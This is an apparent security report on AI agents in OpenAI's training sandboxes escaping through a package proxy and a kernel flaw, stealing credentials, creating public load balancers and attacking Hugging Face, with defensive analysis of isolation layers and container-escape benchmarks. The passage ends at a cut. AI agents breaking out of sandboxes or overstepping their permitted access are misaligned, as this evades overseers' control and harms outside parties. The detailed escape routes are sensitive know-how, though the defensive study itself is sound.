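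On 13 July, agents got Artifactory to fetch and store a Ruby package that they had placed on an outside storage platform. Artifactory deserialized the package's dependency information before checking that it was safe, and without isolating that step. This let the agents run commands on the server. They took the key that Artifactory uses to sign administrator tokens, so they could make valid tokens of their own.

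JFrog's CVE-2026-65617 matches this in both class and effect. It is a deserialization weakness in package handling that a low-privileged user could exploit, possibly to execute code remotely. The general remedies are to use a data format that can't create arbitrary objects, to check the data before deserializing it, and to process packages in a container that has no access to keys. Upgrading alone is not enough after an attack, because a stolen signing key still works until the operator replaces it.

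### Why the repair of 5 and 6 July did not hold

Besides removing the shared credential and blocking the flawed token routes, OpenAI's repair limited the types of request that agents could send to Artifactory.

Some of this worked, and the path that OpenAI had found in its investigation stayed closed. On 6 July, about 12 hours after the rebuilt server came online, three attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed. Agents tried to become administrators again on 9 July but didn't succeed until 13 July, when they used the deserialization flaw.

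The repair fixed the way agents had taken over the server in June, but the rebuilt server kept the fetching functions and internet connection that made it worth attacking. Agents could still reach the internet without administrator rights by getting Artifactory to send requests for them. About 35 hours after the failed attempts, an agent reached the public bug tracker of an open-source project.

Removing the shared credential helps only if the server also rejects requests without credentials. On 8 July, agents could query the server's token service without logging in. The next day, they used part of the web interface to obtain year-long tokens for the anonymous user, although OpenAI had blocked the token routes used in June. Blocking a route does not disable the function behind it, and large products often have another way to reach it.

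JFrog's release notes tie the critical attack to anonymous access and advise against enabling it in production, according to ToolsLib (2026). Disabling it may not have been enough, because Artifactory could still issue a token for the anonymous user through CVE-2026-42018, a flaw listed in JFrog's August advisories. Neither company has linked that flaw to the events of 9 July.

JFrog, the vendor, gives a more favourable account of the repair. It wrote on 5 August that OpenAI was running a fully patched system less than two days after the first security event, and argued that speed of repair is now the leading factor in security. JFrog does not say which event it means. If it means the outage of early July, "fully patched" can only refer to the flaw known at the time, because agents got out through a different one on 8 July. Axios reports that when OpenAI resumed training, it believed it had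 fixed the problem.

Upgrading quickly matters, but the weeks that followed show its limits. Between 27 July and 28 August, an operator on Artifactory's 7.161 branch had to upgrade four times to avoid the flaws JFrog published. The last upgrade was the most urgent because it fixed CVE-2026-82329, which in the default configuration could let someone with network access but no login become an administrator. MITRE's *CVE-2026-82329* gives the flaw a score of 9.8 and records active exploitation, and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *JFrog security advisory (AV26-867)* (2026) also cites reports of attacks.

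An operator who installed every patch on the day it came out would still have had that flaw until the end of August. Removing credentials from the sandboxes would not have helped either, because the attack needed none. Network-level rules limiting what the proxy could contact would have kept working even if the attacker had become the proxy's administrator.

### A boundary that survives the loss of the proxy

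The hardened design starts with default-deny egress, which blocks every outgoing connection that the operator has not specifically allowed. Blocking known bad destinations instead would require the operator to identify them all in advance. Most developers already apply default-deny rules to sandboxes that are meant to be offline. The events of July showed that the same rules must cover every service a sandbox can contact.

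GitLab gives four recommendations for package proxies:

- Block the routes that an installation client never uses, such as those for administration, configuration and token renewal.
- Limit the proxy's own outgoing connections to the registries it serves.
- Monitor the proxy for traffic that doesn't look like package downloads, such as long connections, bulk uploads or repeated requests for missing packages.
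- Treat any internal service that untrusted code can reach as if it faced the open internet.

The advice to treat services as internet-facing has the widest consequences, because it changes which weaknesses an operator will accept. Few administrators would put a package server with a shared password and a public token service on the internet. OpenAI's sandboxes ran code from models chosen for their skill at breaking software, so services there faced a greater threat than they would on the internet.

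Limiting the proxy to a list of named registries would probably have had the largest effect in July. The first site that agents reached on 8 July was a bug tracker, which no package proxy needs to contact, so a firewall enforcing that list would have dropped the connection regardless of the flaw that the agents used. A research laboratory might well include Hugging Face on the list, though, because many models and datasets are hosted there.

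Public registries also accept uploads from almost anyone. The agents stored their false image and their Ruby package on an outside platform that hosts container images and other files. OpenAI does not name the platform, but if Artifactory was supposed to download from it, a list of permitted registries would have allowed both.

A mirror filled in advance closes this gap. The operator decides which packages the tasks need, downloads and checks them on a separate machine, and copies them to a server that has no internet connection. The sandboxes can read from that server but not write to it. The server never fetches anything, so an agent can't reach the internet through an SSRF flaw in it or add a package to it by requesting one. For many package formats, the server can be a plain file server with no user accounts to take over.

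Making an ordinary caching proxy read-only is a weaker measure. If a sandbox requests a package that the proxy doesn't have, the proxy downloads and stores it, so a sandbox with read-only access can still change what other sandboxes find in the cache.

The next table compares these measures with the flaws that OpenAI describes.

| Measure | SSRF | Forged token | Image substitution | Deserialization |
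|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block administrative and token routes | No effect | Stops it | No effect | No effect |
| Limit the proxy to named registries | Blocks sites that are not listed | No effect | Stops it only if the hosting platform is not listed | Stops it only if the hosting platform is not listed |
| Pre-filled, read-only mirror without internet access | Leaves no path to the internet | Stops it if the mirror issues no tokens | Stops it | Stops it, because agents cannot add packages |

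Patching is still necessary with all of these measures in place. A mirror runs software, and agents that took over the mirror could attack any other system it can contact.

#### Two layers of network control

OpenAI made similar changes after the incident. On 20 July it blocked the sandboxes' access to Artifactory, which it later removed from that environment. At first it also denied all outgoing traffic from the sandboxes. In the permanent design, high-risk workloads are allowed neither direct nor transitive internet access. They can use only a cached internet service, and only where a specific workflow needs it. Other research workloads may fetch live pages through that service if OpenAI approves the case.

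For high-risk code, OpenAI now requires network controls both at the sandbox and in the surrounding cluster. Code that takes over a virtual machine may be able to change any filter running inside it, but not one running on separate equipment. The sandbox controls are still useful because they can be limited to what the task needs, whereas a cluster-wide rule has to allow everything that any workload in the cluster needs. The two levels are independent only if one stolen credential can't change both.

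Because of that condition, OpenAI also made a change to prevent workloads and compromised services from modifying their own network boundaries. On 19 July, agents that had gained control of a cluster obtained credentials for OpenAI's cloud account and used them to create public load balancers, which accept traffic from the internet and pass it to internal machines. Rules against outgoing connections don't block this incoming traffic. OpenAI has since added controls that prevent anyone from creating internet-facing load balancers in that environment. The right to change network rules should belong to an account whose credentials never appear on a machine that runs or serves sandboxes.

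#### Name lookups as a way out

Some networks also restrict internet access by filtering DNS, the system that translates names such as example.com into the numerical addresses computers use to connect. The filter refuses to translate forbidden names, but a workload that already has an address can still connect to it, so the network must also block every unapproved address. The DNS server needs the same protections as the package proxy because it also answers sandboxes and contacts outside systems. If a sandbox uses only a few internal services, the server can hold a fixed list of their names and forward no lookups to other servers.

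### What a full air gap would cost

A full air gap would remove every path from the sandboxes to outside networks, including paths through other services. Staff would bring in packages and data through reviewed transfers. The sandboxes would still need a connection to the machines that run the model, so that it can send commands and receive the results, but developers can restrict that connection.

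Some correct solutions would fail. In the test at Amazon described earlier, denying outgoing traffic changed the verdict on 11 of 500 reference solutions, or 2.2 percent. This loss is modest, and a well-stocked mirror should recover part of it. However, the test provides little evidence about solutions that differ from the reference. A model that chose a library missing from the mirror would fail for a reason unrelated to its ability, and training on such results would steer it towards the libraries that the task's author preferred.

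Other tasks would become impossible, like the one that led to the failed attempt of 8 May. An agent had to complete a spreadsheet using documents on Google Drive, but its internet access was blocked. OpenAI had not meant to set an impossible task. After a long search for a solution, the agent tried to get out through Artifactory. Four days later, another agent needed a protein database file that was unavailable and left a note on Artifactory asking whether any other agent had it. The agents' message board grew out of such notes.

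OpenAI found that its models probed their surroundings most when the tools or internet access they expected were missing or broken. In some cases the probing worked and training rewarded it. Impossible tasks had a similar effect in ExploitGym. The 198 tasks that no model has solved are 22 percent of the benchmark but made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Some of these tasks may be impossible for reasons unrelated to the network, so the figure does not measure the effect of an air gap. It does suggest that cutting off access while keeping the tasks that depend on it gives agents more reason to attack the remaining services.

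A developer can reduce the problem by running every reference solution inside the closed environment first and dropping or repairing the tasks that fail. This takes computing time but no new technology. It doesn't help with research that depends on the live internet, such as training a model to browse. Developers can record web pages and replay them, but an agent can't open pages that nobody recorded.

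Blocking internet access therefore hinders some workloads much more than others, and it seems to hinder cyber evaluations, the most dangerous workload, only slightly. ExploitGym supplies the vulnerable code with each task, so a fixed set of debugging tools and libraries should cover most of what else an honest attempt needs. Internet access would mainly let the model look up the answer, which spoils the measurement even if there is no security breach.

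Browsing research needs more network access, but it rarely needs the safeguards against cyberattacks switched off. A laboratory can therefore keep browsing research separate from work that does need them off, using environments that share no proxy, cache or credentials. OpenAI's distinction between high-risk and other workloads provides some of this separation. The cached internet service is the weak point, because both groups may use it. If a request from an ordinary workload can add a page that a high-risk workload then reads, the two are connected again, so each group needs its own copy of the service.

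## The boundary between code and its host

Separate networks do little to isolate two groups of workloads if code from one group can take over a machine that runs both. On most AI platforms, the container is the main barrier to such a takeover.

### How the kernel confines a container

Linux has no single container feature. A container engine such as Docker combines several older mechanisms, each of which restricts something different.

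Namespaces give each container its own file tree, process list and network connections, so a process inside normally can't refer to a file or process outside. Control groups cap processor time and memory, which stops one task from starving the others but doesn't protect their data.

Linux divides the powers of root into about 40 capabilities, including loading code into the kernel and changing network settings. Docker grants a container 14 of them by default. The division matters because the kernel treats root inside a container and root on the host as the same account, unless the operator configures it otherwise.

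System-call filters restrict which kernel operations a process can request. Docker's default filter blocks about 44 of Linux's more than 300 system calls, mostly ones that ordinary programs never need.

The same kernel enforces all of these restrictions. It keeps records of each process's account, capabilities, namespaces and filter in its own memory and checks them when the process makes a system call. A single flaw that lets a process write to kernel memory can therefore defeat several layers at once, because the process can change its own records, become root on the host and leave its namespaces.

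The filter and the missing capabilities help before that point by reducing the amount of kernel code a process can reach. They don't protect against a flaw in a system call the filter permits, and the filter has to permit most calls for ordinary programs to work.

### Flaws in the software that starts containers

An attacker can also defeat all the restrictions at once by attacking the program that sets them up. For Docker, Podman and Kubernetes, that program is normally runc (Cloud Native Computing Foundation, *runc container breakout vulnerabilities*, 2025). To start a container, runc creates the namespaces, assembles a file tree from the container's image, blocks access to sensitive kernel settings, gives up capabilities, installs the filter and finally runs the program that the image specifies. Until that last step, runc has root rights on the host while it works with files that the image's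 author chose.

Each flaw in the table could give an attacker control of the host. The last two are in NVIDIA's software for containers that use graphics processors (GPUs).

| Flaw | Software | What the software failed to do | Severity | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2019-5736 | runc | Protect its own program file from the container | 8.6 | Releases after 1.0-rc6 |
| CVE-2024-21626 | runc | Close its access to a host directory | 8.6 | 1.1.12 |
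| CVE-2025-31133 | runc | Verify the blank file it places over kernel settings | 7.3 | 1.2.8, 1.3.3, 1.4.0-rc.3 |
| CVE-2025-52565 | runc | Verify the console device it attaches | 7.3 | 1.2.8, 1.3.3, 1.4.0-rc.3 |
| CVE-2025-52881 | runc | Verify which kernel file it was writing to | 7.3 | 1.2.8, 1.3.3, 1.4.0-rc.3 |
| CVE-2024-0132 | NVIDIA Container Toolkit | Keep what it had checked from changing before use | 9.0 | 1.16.2 |
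| CVE-2025-23266 | NVIDIA Container Toolkit | Restrict the settings it passed to a helper program | 9.0 | 1.17.8 |

A 2019 flaw in runc let a process in a container overwrite the runc program file on the host, so the attacker's version ran as root the next time the host used runc. The fix makes runc run from a protected copy of itself.

The January 2024 flaw involved a file descriptor, a program's reference to a file or directory it has opened. Sarai (2024), a runc maintainer, explains in *runc* that runc leaked a descriptor that a process in the container could use to reach the host's files. OSV's *CVE-2024-21626* (2024) rates the flaw 8.6. According to Launchpad's *CVE 2024-21626*, an attacker could exploit it when runc started a container from a malicious image or ran an additional command in an existing container. The second case is a particular concern for AI developers because some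 of their systems run every command the model issues this way, many times per task.

The three runc flaws of November 2025 all bypassed its protection of special files through which Linux exposes kernel settings. In two of them, runc assumed that a file in the container was a harmless device, although an attacker could replace it with a link to a sensitive file. In the third, an attacker could redirect one of runc's writes to a different kernel file. CNCF says that all three allow a full breakout from the container, yet each has a severity score of only 7.3. CNCF adds that an attacker who escapes on a Kubernetes machine may gain control of the other pods there and could then compromise the cluster.

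Patches for this kind of software have a poor record of fixing flaws completely. Ubuntu's *USN-7851-1* (2025) traces CVE-2025-52881 to an incomplete fix for another runc flaw from 2019. Advance warning also goes mainly to companies that distribute the software. Sarai (2025) sent the November notice, *runc container breakouts via procfs writes*, to runc's security list on 16 October and published it on 5 November. A laboratory that only runs runc and doesn't follow that list would have learned of the flaws at the same time as attackers.

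CNCF considers the risk much lower for an operator who runs only vetted images. Many AI developers can't rely on that, because their tasks come from thousands of outside software projects. OpenAI's agents also substituted an image in the package proxy's cache. If a machine with an outdated runc had started a container from that image, a flaw of this type could have let whoever controlled the container take over the machine.

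The foundation also recommends running programs in the container under an ordinary account instead of root. The advice is good, but training systems often cannot follow it. Amazon's sandboxes give the model's code administrator rights, presumably because many programming tasks involve installing system software.

### The extra software that GPUs need

A container cannot normally access the host's GPU. NVIDIA's Container Toolkit provides that access by adding the GPU's device files and driver libraries to the container as it starts. Like runc, the toolkit runs with high privileges on the host while handling files from the image.

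CERT-EU's *Critical Vulnerability in NVIDIA Container Toolkit* (2024) classifies CVE-2024-0132 as a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw, meaning an attacker could change something after the toolkit checked it but before the toolkit used it. NVIDIA released a fix in September 2024, but researchers at the cloud security company Wiz found a bypass, CVE-2025-23359.

In CVE-2025-23266, the toolkit started a helper program with the host's privileges. Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) NVIDIA Container Toolkit Environment Variable Handling Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability* (2025) reports that no check restricted the helper's environment variables, the named settings that a program reads when it starts. Some of these settings determine which code the program loads, and INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025) lists the flaw as an untrusted search path. NVIDIA received the report of the flaw on 5 June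 2025, and the public record dates from 17 July.

These flaws are more serious in a shared GPU cloud than on a company's own machines because customers supply their own images and may share a machine with other customers. The Hacker News' *Critical NVIDIA Container Toolkit Flaw* (2025) reports Wiz's estimate that CVE-2025-23266 affected 37 percent of cloud environments and could have exposed the data and proprietary models of every customer on the same hardware. Wiz sells cloud security, so it has some interest in a high estimate, but its advice doesn't depend on the figure. It recommends that designers of shared systems assume the container will fail and add at least one stronger barrier, such as virtualization.

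### A public kernel flaw on OpenAI's cluster

An attacker can exploit the flaws in runc and NVIDIA's toolkit when a container starts or receives a new command, but can exploit a kernel flaw at any time while a process is running. On 4 July 2026, a researcher released code that exploited CVE-2026-53362, a flaw in how Linux handles IPv6, the newer version of the internet protocol. UW–Madison's *Cybersecurity Announcement*, a notice to the university's administrators, describes an out-of-bounds write, in which the kernel miscalculated the space needed for some network data and wrote past the end of that space. An ordinary user inside a container could exploit this to become root on the host. The flaw dates from kernel version 6.0, and the fixed versions include 6.12.95 and 7.1.3.

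OpenAI's agents used the flaw 15 days after the code appeared. By then they were already running commands outside their own sandbox, in a container that belonged to Artifactory, the package proxy. The flaw gave them root on the machine hosting that container, and from there they moved into connected systems.

An operator who waited for evidence of attacks would have patched too late. Four days after the agents succeeded, the university wrote in its notice that nobody had reported exploitation. CISA did not list the flaw as exploited until 27 August, more than five weeks after the agents' success, according to SOCRadar's *CVE-2026-53362*. The same page gives the flaw a severity of 7.8 and an exploit-prediction score of 1 percent, which estimates how likely attackers are to use it in the near future. More than half of all flaws with such a score have a higher one.

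Ordinary severity scores also understate the danger of local flaws in a sandbox. These flaws score lower because an attacker must already be able to run programs on the machine to use them. That requirement is a real obstacle for someone attacking an office server, but every sandbox user can run programs from the start.

An operator can't treat every kernel flaw as an emergency, either. In *Linux kernel CVEs published since 2026-07-01*, Sultan (2026) counted 481 in a little over three weeks, about 20 a day. Sultan judged that in general none of them justified patching outside the normal schedule, but singled out a few as urgent for particular kinds of system. A laboratory could sort flaws similarly by testing whether code in one of its sandboxes can reach them.

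#### Two opposite pieces of advice about user namespaces

A user namespace gives a container its own set of user IDs, so the operator can map root in the container to an unprivileged account on the host. CNCF recommends this as a defense against the runc flaws because an attacker who tricks runc into exposing a sensitive file won't have permission to write to it.

UW–Madison recommends setting the number of permitted user namespaces to zero as a temporary measure against the kernel flaw. Many Linux systems let any user create a new user namespace and act as root inside it. This gives the user no extra access to the host's files, but it exposes parts of the kernel that only root could otherwise reach, including some networking code.

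An operator can follow both recommendations by distinguishing who creates the namespace. runc should create one when it sets up the container, and the system-call filter should prevent code inside the container from creating more. Setting the namespace limit to zero blocks both, so an operator who does this as a quick fix for a kernel flaw may remove a protection against the next runc flaw.

### How well models escape from containers

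*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain et al., 2026) measured whether AI models can exploit these kinds of weaknesses. Most of the team works at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Their benchmark, SandboxEscapeBench, has 18 tasks: four with weaknesses in Kubernetes, eight in a container's configuration or runtime, and six in the kernel or its isolation features.

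In each task, the model controls a command shell in a container and has to read a secret file outside it. The container runs inside a virtual machine, which still confines a model that escapes the container. The researchers tell the model that its goal is to escape, but not which weakness they planted. Every weakness is publicly known, and the team confirmed that each task was possible by writing a working solution.

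Each model made 90 attempts, five at each task. The first group of models could process up to 2.5 million tokens (fragments of text) per attempt, and a later group up to 100 million. The success rates below for the later group are calculated from the number of failures that Marchand and colleagues report, assuming that each of these models also made 90 attempts.

| Model | Token limit per attempt | Successful attempts |
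|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2.5 million | 16% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.5 million | 18% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.5 million | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5 million | 49% |
| GPT-5 | 2.5 million | 50% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 million | about 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | about 66% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 100 million | about 67% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100 million | about 84% |

The paper's later discussion also gives a figure of 56 percent for Opus 4.5, without explaining the difference. In the first group, no model solved any task in the two hardest of five difficulty levels. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced less than five months after releasing Opus 4.5, solved every task at least once. Part of the improvement comes from a larger token allowance, because the newer models had 40 times as many tokens and success rates had risen steadily with the token limit in the earlier tests. The higher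 success rates still matter to developers whose evaluations also use large allowances.

In all 14 of Mythos Preview's failures, and in about half or more of the other new models' failures, the sandbox stopped responding, usually because the model's own exploit had crashed it. In ordinary use, a crash would end the attempt and might alert the operator. But it would alert nobody on a platform where sandboxes often crash for reasons unrelated to an attack and the software replaces them automatically, so operators should investigate unexplained kernel crashes as possible attacks.

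The benchmark measures how much a developer can lose through one mistake or one missing patch. Its scores do not give the probability that a model will escape from a well-maintained container, because the researchers put a weakness in every container they tested. Many attempts cost around a dollar, so an attacker could afford to repeat them. The researchers also found four unintended ways out and had to close them. Two of these used default login details on the virtual machine.

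Marchand and colleagues conclude that developers should treat ordinary Docker isolation as insufficient by default. They cite the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which considers hypervisor isolation the minimum and advises putting a restricted container inside the virtual machine. The benchmark did not cover escapes from virtual machines, so it provides no evidence of how well a hypervisor would prevent them.

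### What stronger boundaries expose and cost

A user-space kernel, such as gVisor, and a microVM both prevent sandboxed code from calling the host kernel directly. To escape gVisor, an attacker normally needs a flaw in gVisor and then a second one in the small part of the host kernel that gVisor uses.

An attacker who compromises the guest kernel in a microVM still has to break through the hypervisor or one of the virtual devices that connect the guest to its disk and network. Firecracker, which Amazon developed, provides very few of these devices because each one adds code that can be attacked. Kata Containers runs ordinary container images inside lightweight virtual machines, using either Firecracker or a larger program such as QEMU. A dedicated machine removes the shared kernel and hypervisor, so the remaining routes of attack are the network, the firmware and anything that persists from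 one user to the next.

The best-known performance figures are several years old. Young and colleagues measured gVisor in 2019, and Agache and colleagues, who developed Firecracker, published their figures in 2020.

| Boundary | What stands between the code and the host | Start time | Extra memory | System calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain container | Restrictions enforced by the shared kernel | Fastest | Almost none | Direct |
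| gVisor | gVisor, then a small part of the host kernel | Close to a container's | Modest | Simple calls at least 2.2 times slower (2019) |
| Firecracker | Guest kernel, then a hypervisor with few devices | Under 125 milliseconds (2020) | About 3 MB (2020), plus the guest's kernel | Handled by the guest kernel |
| Kata Containers with QEMU | Guest kernel, then a hypervisor with more devices | Longer than Firecracker's | About 131 MB for QEMU (2020), plus the guest's kernel | Handled by the guest kernel |
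| Dedicated machine | No shared kernel or hypervisor | Often minutes | A whole machine | Direct |

gVisor's worst result in 2019 was for opening files through its separate file service, which took 216 times as long as in a plain container. Software builds open a great many files, so this would matter for coding tasks. gVisor's developers have since changed how it intercepts calls and opens files, and a laboratory should measure its own workload before ruling gVisor out on the basis of that number.

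Slower commands matter less in AI sandboxes than on a busy web server, because the sandboxes spend most of their time waiting for the model. At Amazon, waiting took up 74 to 91 percent of a sandbox's lifetime, so a boundary that doubled the time of every command would lengthen that lifetime by only 9 to 26 percent.

Start time matters even less. At DeepSeek's rate of 3 million sandboxes a day on 160 machines, a 125-millisecond delay per sandbox adds up to about 40 minutes per machine per day, and these delays can overlap because each machine can start many sandboxes at once.

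Memory is a greater constraint, because idle sandboxes still occupy it. On a machine with 3,200 sandboxes, Firecracker would use about 10 GB at 3 MB per sandbox, and QEMU about 420 GB at 131 MB. The guest kernels and their file caches need additional memory. A developer could probably run this many sandboxes with Firecracker but would have to run fewer with QEMU.

A rented machine is often already a virtual machine, so developers who rent also have to choose between nested virtual machines and bare-metal machines, as Amazon's team described. Not every provider offers nested virtualization, and it slows some operations.

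#### Why GPUs are harder to isolate

Using a GPU weakens the case for each of the lighter options. In a plain container, the code calls NVIDIA's driver in the host kernel, a large and complicated program. gVisor can pass GPU requests to the same driver, so the code can still reach a flaw in it.

A hypervisor can instead assign a physical GPU to one virtual machine, which then runs its own driver. This isolates the sandbox much more strongly but gives up most of the benefits of sharing. Nobody else can use that GPU, or that partition of it if the hardware supports partitioning, while the sandbox sits idle. The host also has to reserve all of the virtual machine's memory in advance. Amazon designed Firecracker without support for assigning GPUs, so operators normally have to use a larger program such as QEMU.

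Most sandboxes in this field do not need a GPU. The model runs on GPUs elsewhere and sends commands to a sandbox that only edits files and runs tests. A laboratory can therefore run ordinary coding and cyber tasks in microVMs without GPUs and reserve dedicated machines for tasks in which the model trains networks or writes GPU code. This also keeps NVIDIA's toolkit, which has had critical flaws, off the machines that run most of the untrusted code.

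### When a virtual machine shares too much

A virtual machine's protection also depends on what its operator connects to it. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop assistant, runs its agent in a Linux virtual machine on the user's Mac, under a low-privilege account with filtered system calls. Users choose which folders the agent may work on. In July 2026, The Hacker News reported that researchers at Accomplish AI had made the agent read and write files far outside the chosen folder.

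Cowork gave the virtual machine read and write access to the Mac's entire file system and relied on the guest kernel to limit that access to the guest's root account. The researchers used a recently disclosed flaw in the guest kernel, CVE-2026-46331, to give the agent's ordinary account root privileges. The agent could then access any file that the Mac's user could, including stored passwords and keys. Because this took only one kernel flaw and none in the hypervisor, the virtual machine protected those files about as well as a container would.

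Accomplish estimated that the problem affected about 500,000 people. Anthropic closed the report as informative without issuing a fix. The latest version of Cowork runs the agent in the cloud by default, which avoids the problem, but people who choose to run it locally remain exposed. The Hacker News article at one point describes the flaw as patched, apparently referring to the new default.

Accomplish argues that faster patching would not solve this, because a given system nearly always has another unpatched kernel flaw. The number of kernel flaws published that month supports the argument. It proposes sharing only the folders that the user has connected, or at least making the rest read-only. If only those folders were shared, a guest-kernel flaw would give the agent root over a machine that contains nothing else of value. Checking which folders are shared, and whether they are writable,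 also applies to a laboratory's sandboxes, where shared package caches and result folders serve a similar purpose.

Hypervisors also have flaws. CVE-2026-53360, one of the 481 kernel flaws that Sultan reviewed, let a guest become root on the host. It affected hosts that run untrusted guests with AMD's SEV-SNP, a feature that encrypts a guest's memory to protect it from the host. Only operators who had turned on this feature for extra security needed to patch this flaw urgently.

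### Root in the virtual machine at OpenAI

On 9 July, two of OpenAI's agents, working separately, gained root access to the virtual machine beneath the container. When one of them tried to contact the internet directly, OpenAI's outbound rules still blocked it.

OpenAI does not say where it enforced those rules, but the refusal suggests that it did so outside the virtual machine, beyond the agent's control. The rules still worked after the container had failed, as an independent layer should, and the agent needed the package proxy to get around them.

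On 20 July, OpenAI began requiring every workload in its research sandbox to run in a microVM. In the longer term, it plans to require virtual-machine-based sandboxes for high-risk or untrusted model code. If each workload has its own microVM, an agent that compromises the kernel gains control of a machine with no other workloads on it. How much this improves on the earlier design depends on how many containers shared each virtual machine, which OpenAI doesn't disclose.

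The requirement would not have prevented the escape of 19 July, because the container that failed belonged to the package proxy, not a sandbox. If a laboratory runs its models' code in microVMs but leaves the supporting services in plain containers, those services have the weakest boundary, and the models can still contact them. To address this, a separate part of OpenAI's plan is to isolate, restrict or replace the services that remain within reach.

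### An isolated container as a launch point

The machine the agents used outside OpenAI was also a sandbox. It ran on Modal and belonged to a Modal customer whose application compiled and ran code for cybersecurity exercises. Modal's *A note on the Hugging Face agent incident* says that the application accepted code from anyone on the internet without a login. The agents sent it code and, by the evening of 9 July, had an interactive shell with root access in the customer's container.

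Modal says that its isolation held and that no other customer's workload was affected. Modal is describing its own product, but OpenAI, which reconstructed the agents' actions separately, describes no access beyond that one container. The agents also had little reason to attack Modal, because the container already gave them the internet-connected computer they were looking for.

Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) quotes Modal's technology chief as saying that the customer's code "had a vulnerability that was exploited". The vulnerability seems to have been the missing login, since the application was meant to run strangers' code. Modal could reasonably say that its platform had done its job of protecting Modal and its other customers, but this kind of isolation does not protect outsiders. From inside the container, the agents queried other companies'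 services with exposed credentials, relayed traffic and launched their attack on Hugging Face.

Modal advises customers to require a login for anything on the public internet, accept connections only from approved addresses, and limit outgoing traffic to what the application needs. Requiring a login might not have been enough. OpenAI records that some hours before agents first ran code in the application, they had shared a key for the exercise software and instructions for exploiting the application on their message board. It doesn't say what the key would have unlocked. Limits on outgoing traffic would have worked even if the agents could log in, because a service that compiles and tests submitted code doesn't need to contact Hugging Face.

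## Data pipelines that execute what users upload

Unlike the Modal customer's application, which was built to run strangers' code, Hugging Face's dataset workers were only supposed to read the files users uploaded. On 11 July 2026, OpenAI's agents uploaded files that made those workers expose their own secrets and then run commands.

### Why a hosting platform opens its users' files

Hugging Face hosts more than a million models, according to the blog Hive Security, and almost anyone can publish one. The platform also opens uploaded datasets so that users can see what they contain without downloading many gigabytes. Its workers read the files, show the first rows on a web page and make the contents searchable. Hosting platforms also run uploaded models so that visitors can try them before downloading them.

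Datasets come in many layouts, so an uploader can include a configuration file that lists which files to load and how to read them. One loader can then handle thousands of different datasets, but text from a stranger helps determine what a program on the company's servers will open.

*Hugging Face Hacked* (Chizhik, 2026) says the flaws the agents used were convenience features, and argues that anyone who processes outside data needs the same controls as for a CI runner, a machine that automatically builds and tests each software change. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs says in SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack* that dataset pipelines already get the same scrutiny as build systems, "which is almost none". If he is right, copying the controls of a typical CI runner would achieve little, but the comparison is still useful because people who run build systems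 at least know that they are running code.

### Parsing a file and executing it

When a program parses a file, such as a table saved as plain text, it converts the bytes into numbers, text or images. The file's author chooses the values, but the programmer has already decided what the program does with them. When a program executes a file, such as a Python script, the file's author also decides what the program does. Security problems tend to arise with formats that look like data but give the file's author some control over the program that reads them.

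Python's pickle format is the best-known example in machine learning. Like the Ruby data that OpenAI's agents used against Artifactory, a pickle file can run code when a program loads it. The file contains instructions for rebuilding saved objects, and these can include calls to functions chosen by the file's author. Python's documentation warns users to load only pickles they trust. PyTorch, a widely used library for training neural networks, has long saved model weights in this format, so for years opening someone else's model could run their code.

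One defense is to scan uploads for dangerous pickles, as Hugging Face does by checking for suspicious function calls. But in February 2025, the security company ReversingLabs reported two malicious models that the scanner had not flagged. Another defense is to restrict the loader. Since version 2.6, released in January 2025, PyTorch has blocked most function calls by default when it loads a file. Earlier versions offered the same restriction as an option, but a flaw in it, CVE-2025-32434, still let a malicious file run code.

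Hugging Face's safetensors format avoids the problem by leaving out the instructions. A safetensors file starts by listing each array's name, number type, dimensions and position. The rest of the file is the numbers, which the loading program only has to copy into memory. The security firm Trail of Bits audited the safetensors library in 2023 and found no flaw that would let a file run code.

A model with safe weights can still be unsafe, because its repository usually contains other files. Some models come with their own Python code, which Hugging Face's Transformers library is supposed to run only if the user explicitly allows it. Hive Security describes a fake copy of an OpenAI model whose loading script installed information-stealing malware on Windows machines. Within 18 hours, the fake had become the top trending model on Hugging Face, with 244,000 downloads. Nobody knows how many downloaders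 ran the script.

Configuration files can also carry an attack. Rankiteo, which tracks security incidents, lists a critical Transformers flaw, CVE-2026-4372, that let a malicious model configuration run code. Version 5.3.0 fixed it by blocking the internal settings that the attack relied on. Users who accepted only safetensors weights would probably have been just as exposed, because the flaw was in how Transformers handled the configuration file, not the weights.

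### What Wiz found in 2024

In work published in April 2024, two years before the July intrusion, researchers at Wiz uploaded a malicious pickle-based model to Hugging Face. When the platform loaded the model to answer requests, their code ran in a container on a Kubernetes cluster that served many customers.

From that container, the researchers could contact the cloud provider's metadata service, which gives each machine temporary credentials. Those credentials let them act as the machine and read secrets stored in the cluster. Wiz concluded that an attacker could have used this access to reach other customers' models and data. Wiz also found that an application in Spaces, where Hugging Face runs small applications for its users, could write to an internal registry of container images that other customers' applications also used.

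Hugging Face fixed the problems Wiz reported and introduced continuous security monitoring and yearly penetration tests. It continued to accept pickle files because many users depended on them.

In May 2024 Wiz described a similar weakness at Replicate, which runs models that customers submit as containers. Running customers' code is part of the service, so a safer file format could not have solved the problem. A malicious container could interfere with an internal connection to a queue that held requests from several customers. An attacker could have read other customers' inputs or changed the answers they received. Replicate fixed the flaw after Wiz reported it in January, and later encrypted its internal traffic and restricted the network privileges of model containers.

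Among other measures, Wiz advised Hugging Face to stop containers from contacting the metadata service. noze reports that Hugging Face blocked this access across the affected cluster only after the July 2026 intrusion. Hugging Face may well have followed the advice in 2024 for the systems that ran models, but it evidently had not done so for the cluster that processed datasets.

### How the agents got into the dataset workers

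By 11 July the agents had tokens from real Hugging Face users and could upload datasets. They had earlier tried to make a worker fetch data from the cloud metadata service. This failed, according to the security company Elastic, because the loader checked remote addresses against an allowlist. The agents then turned to files that were already on the worker.

#### A dataset that pointed to the worker's own files

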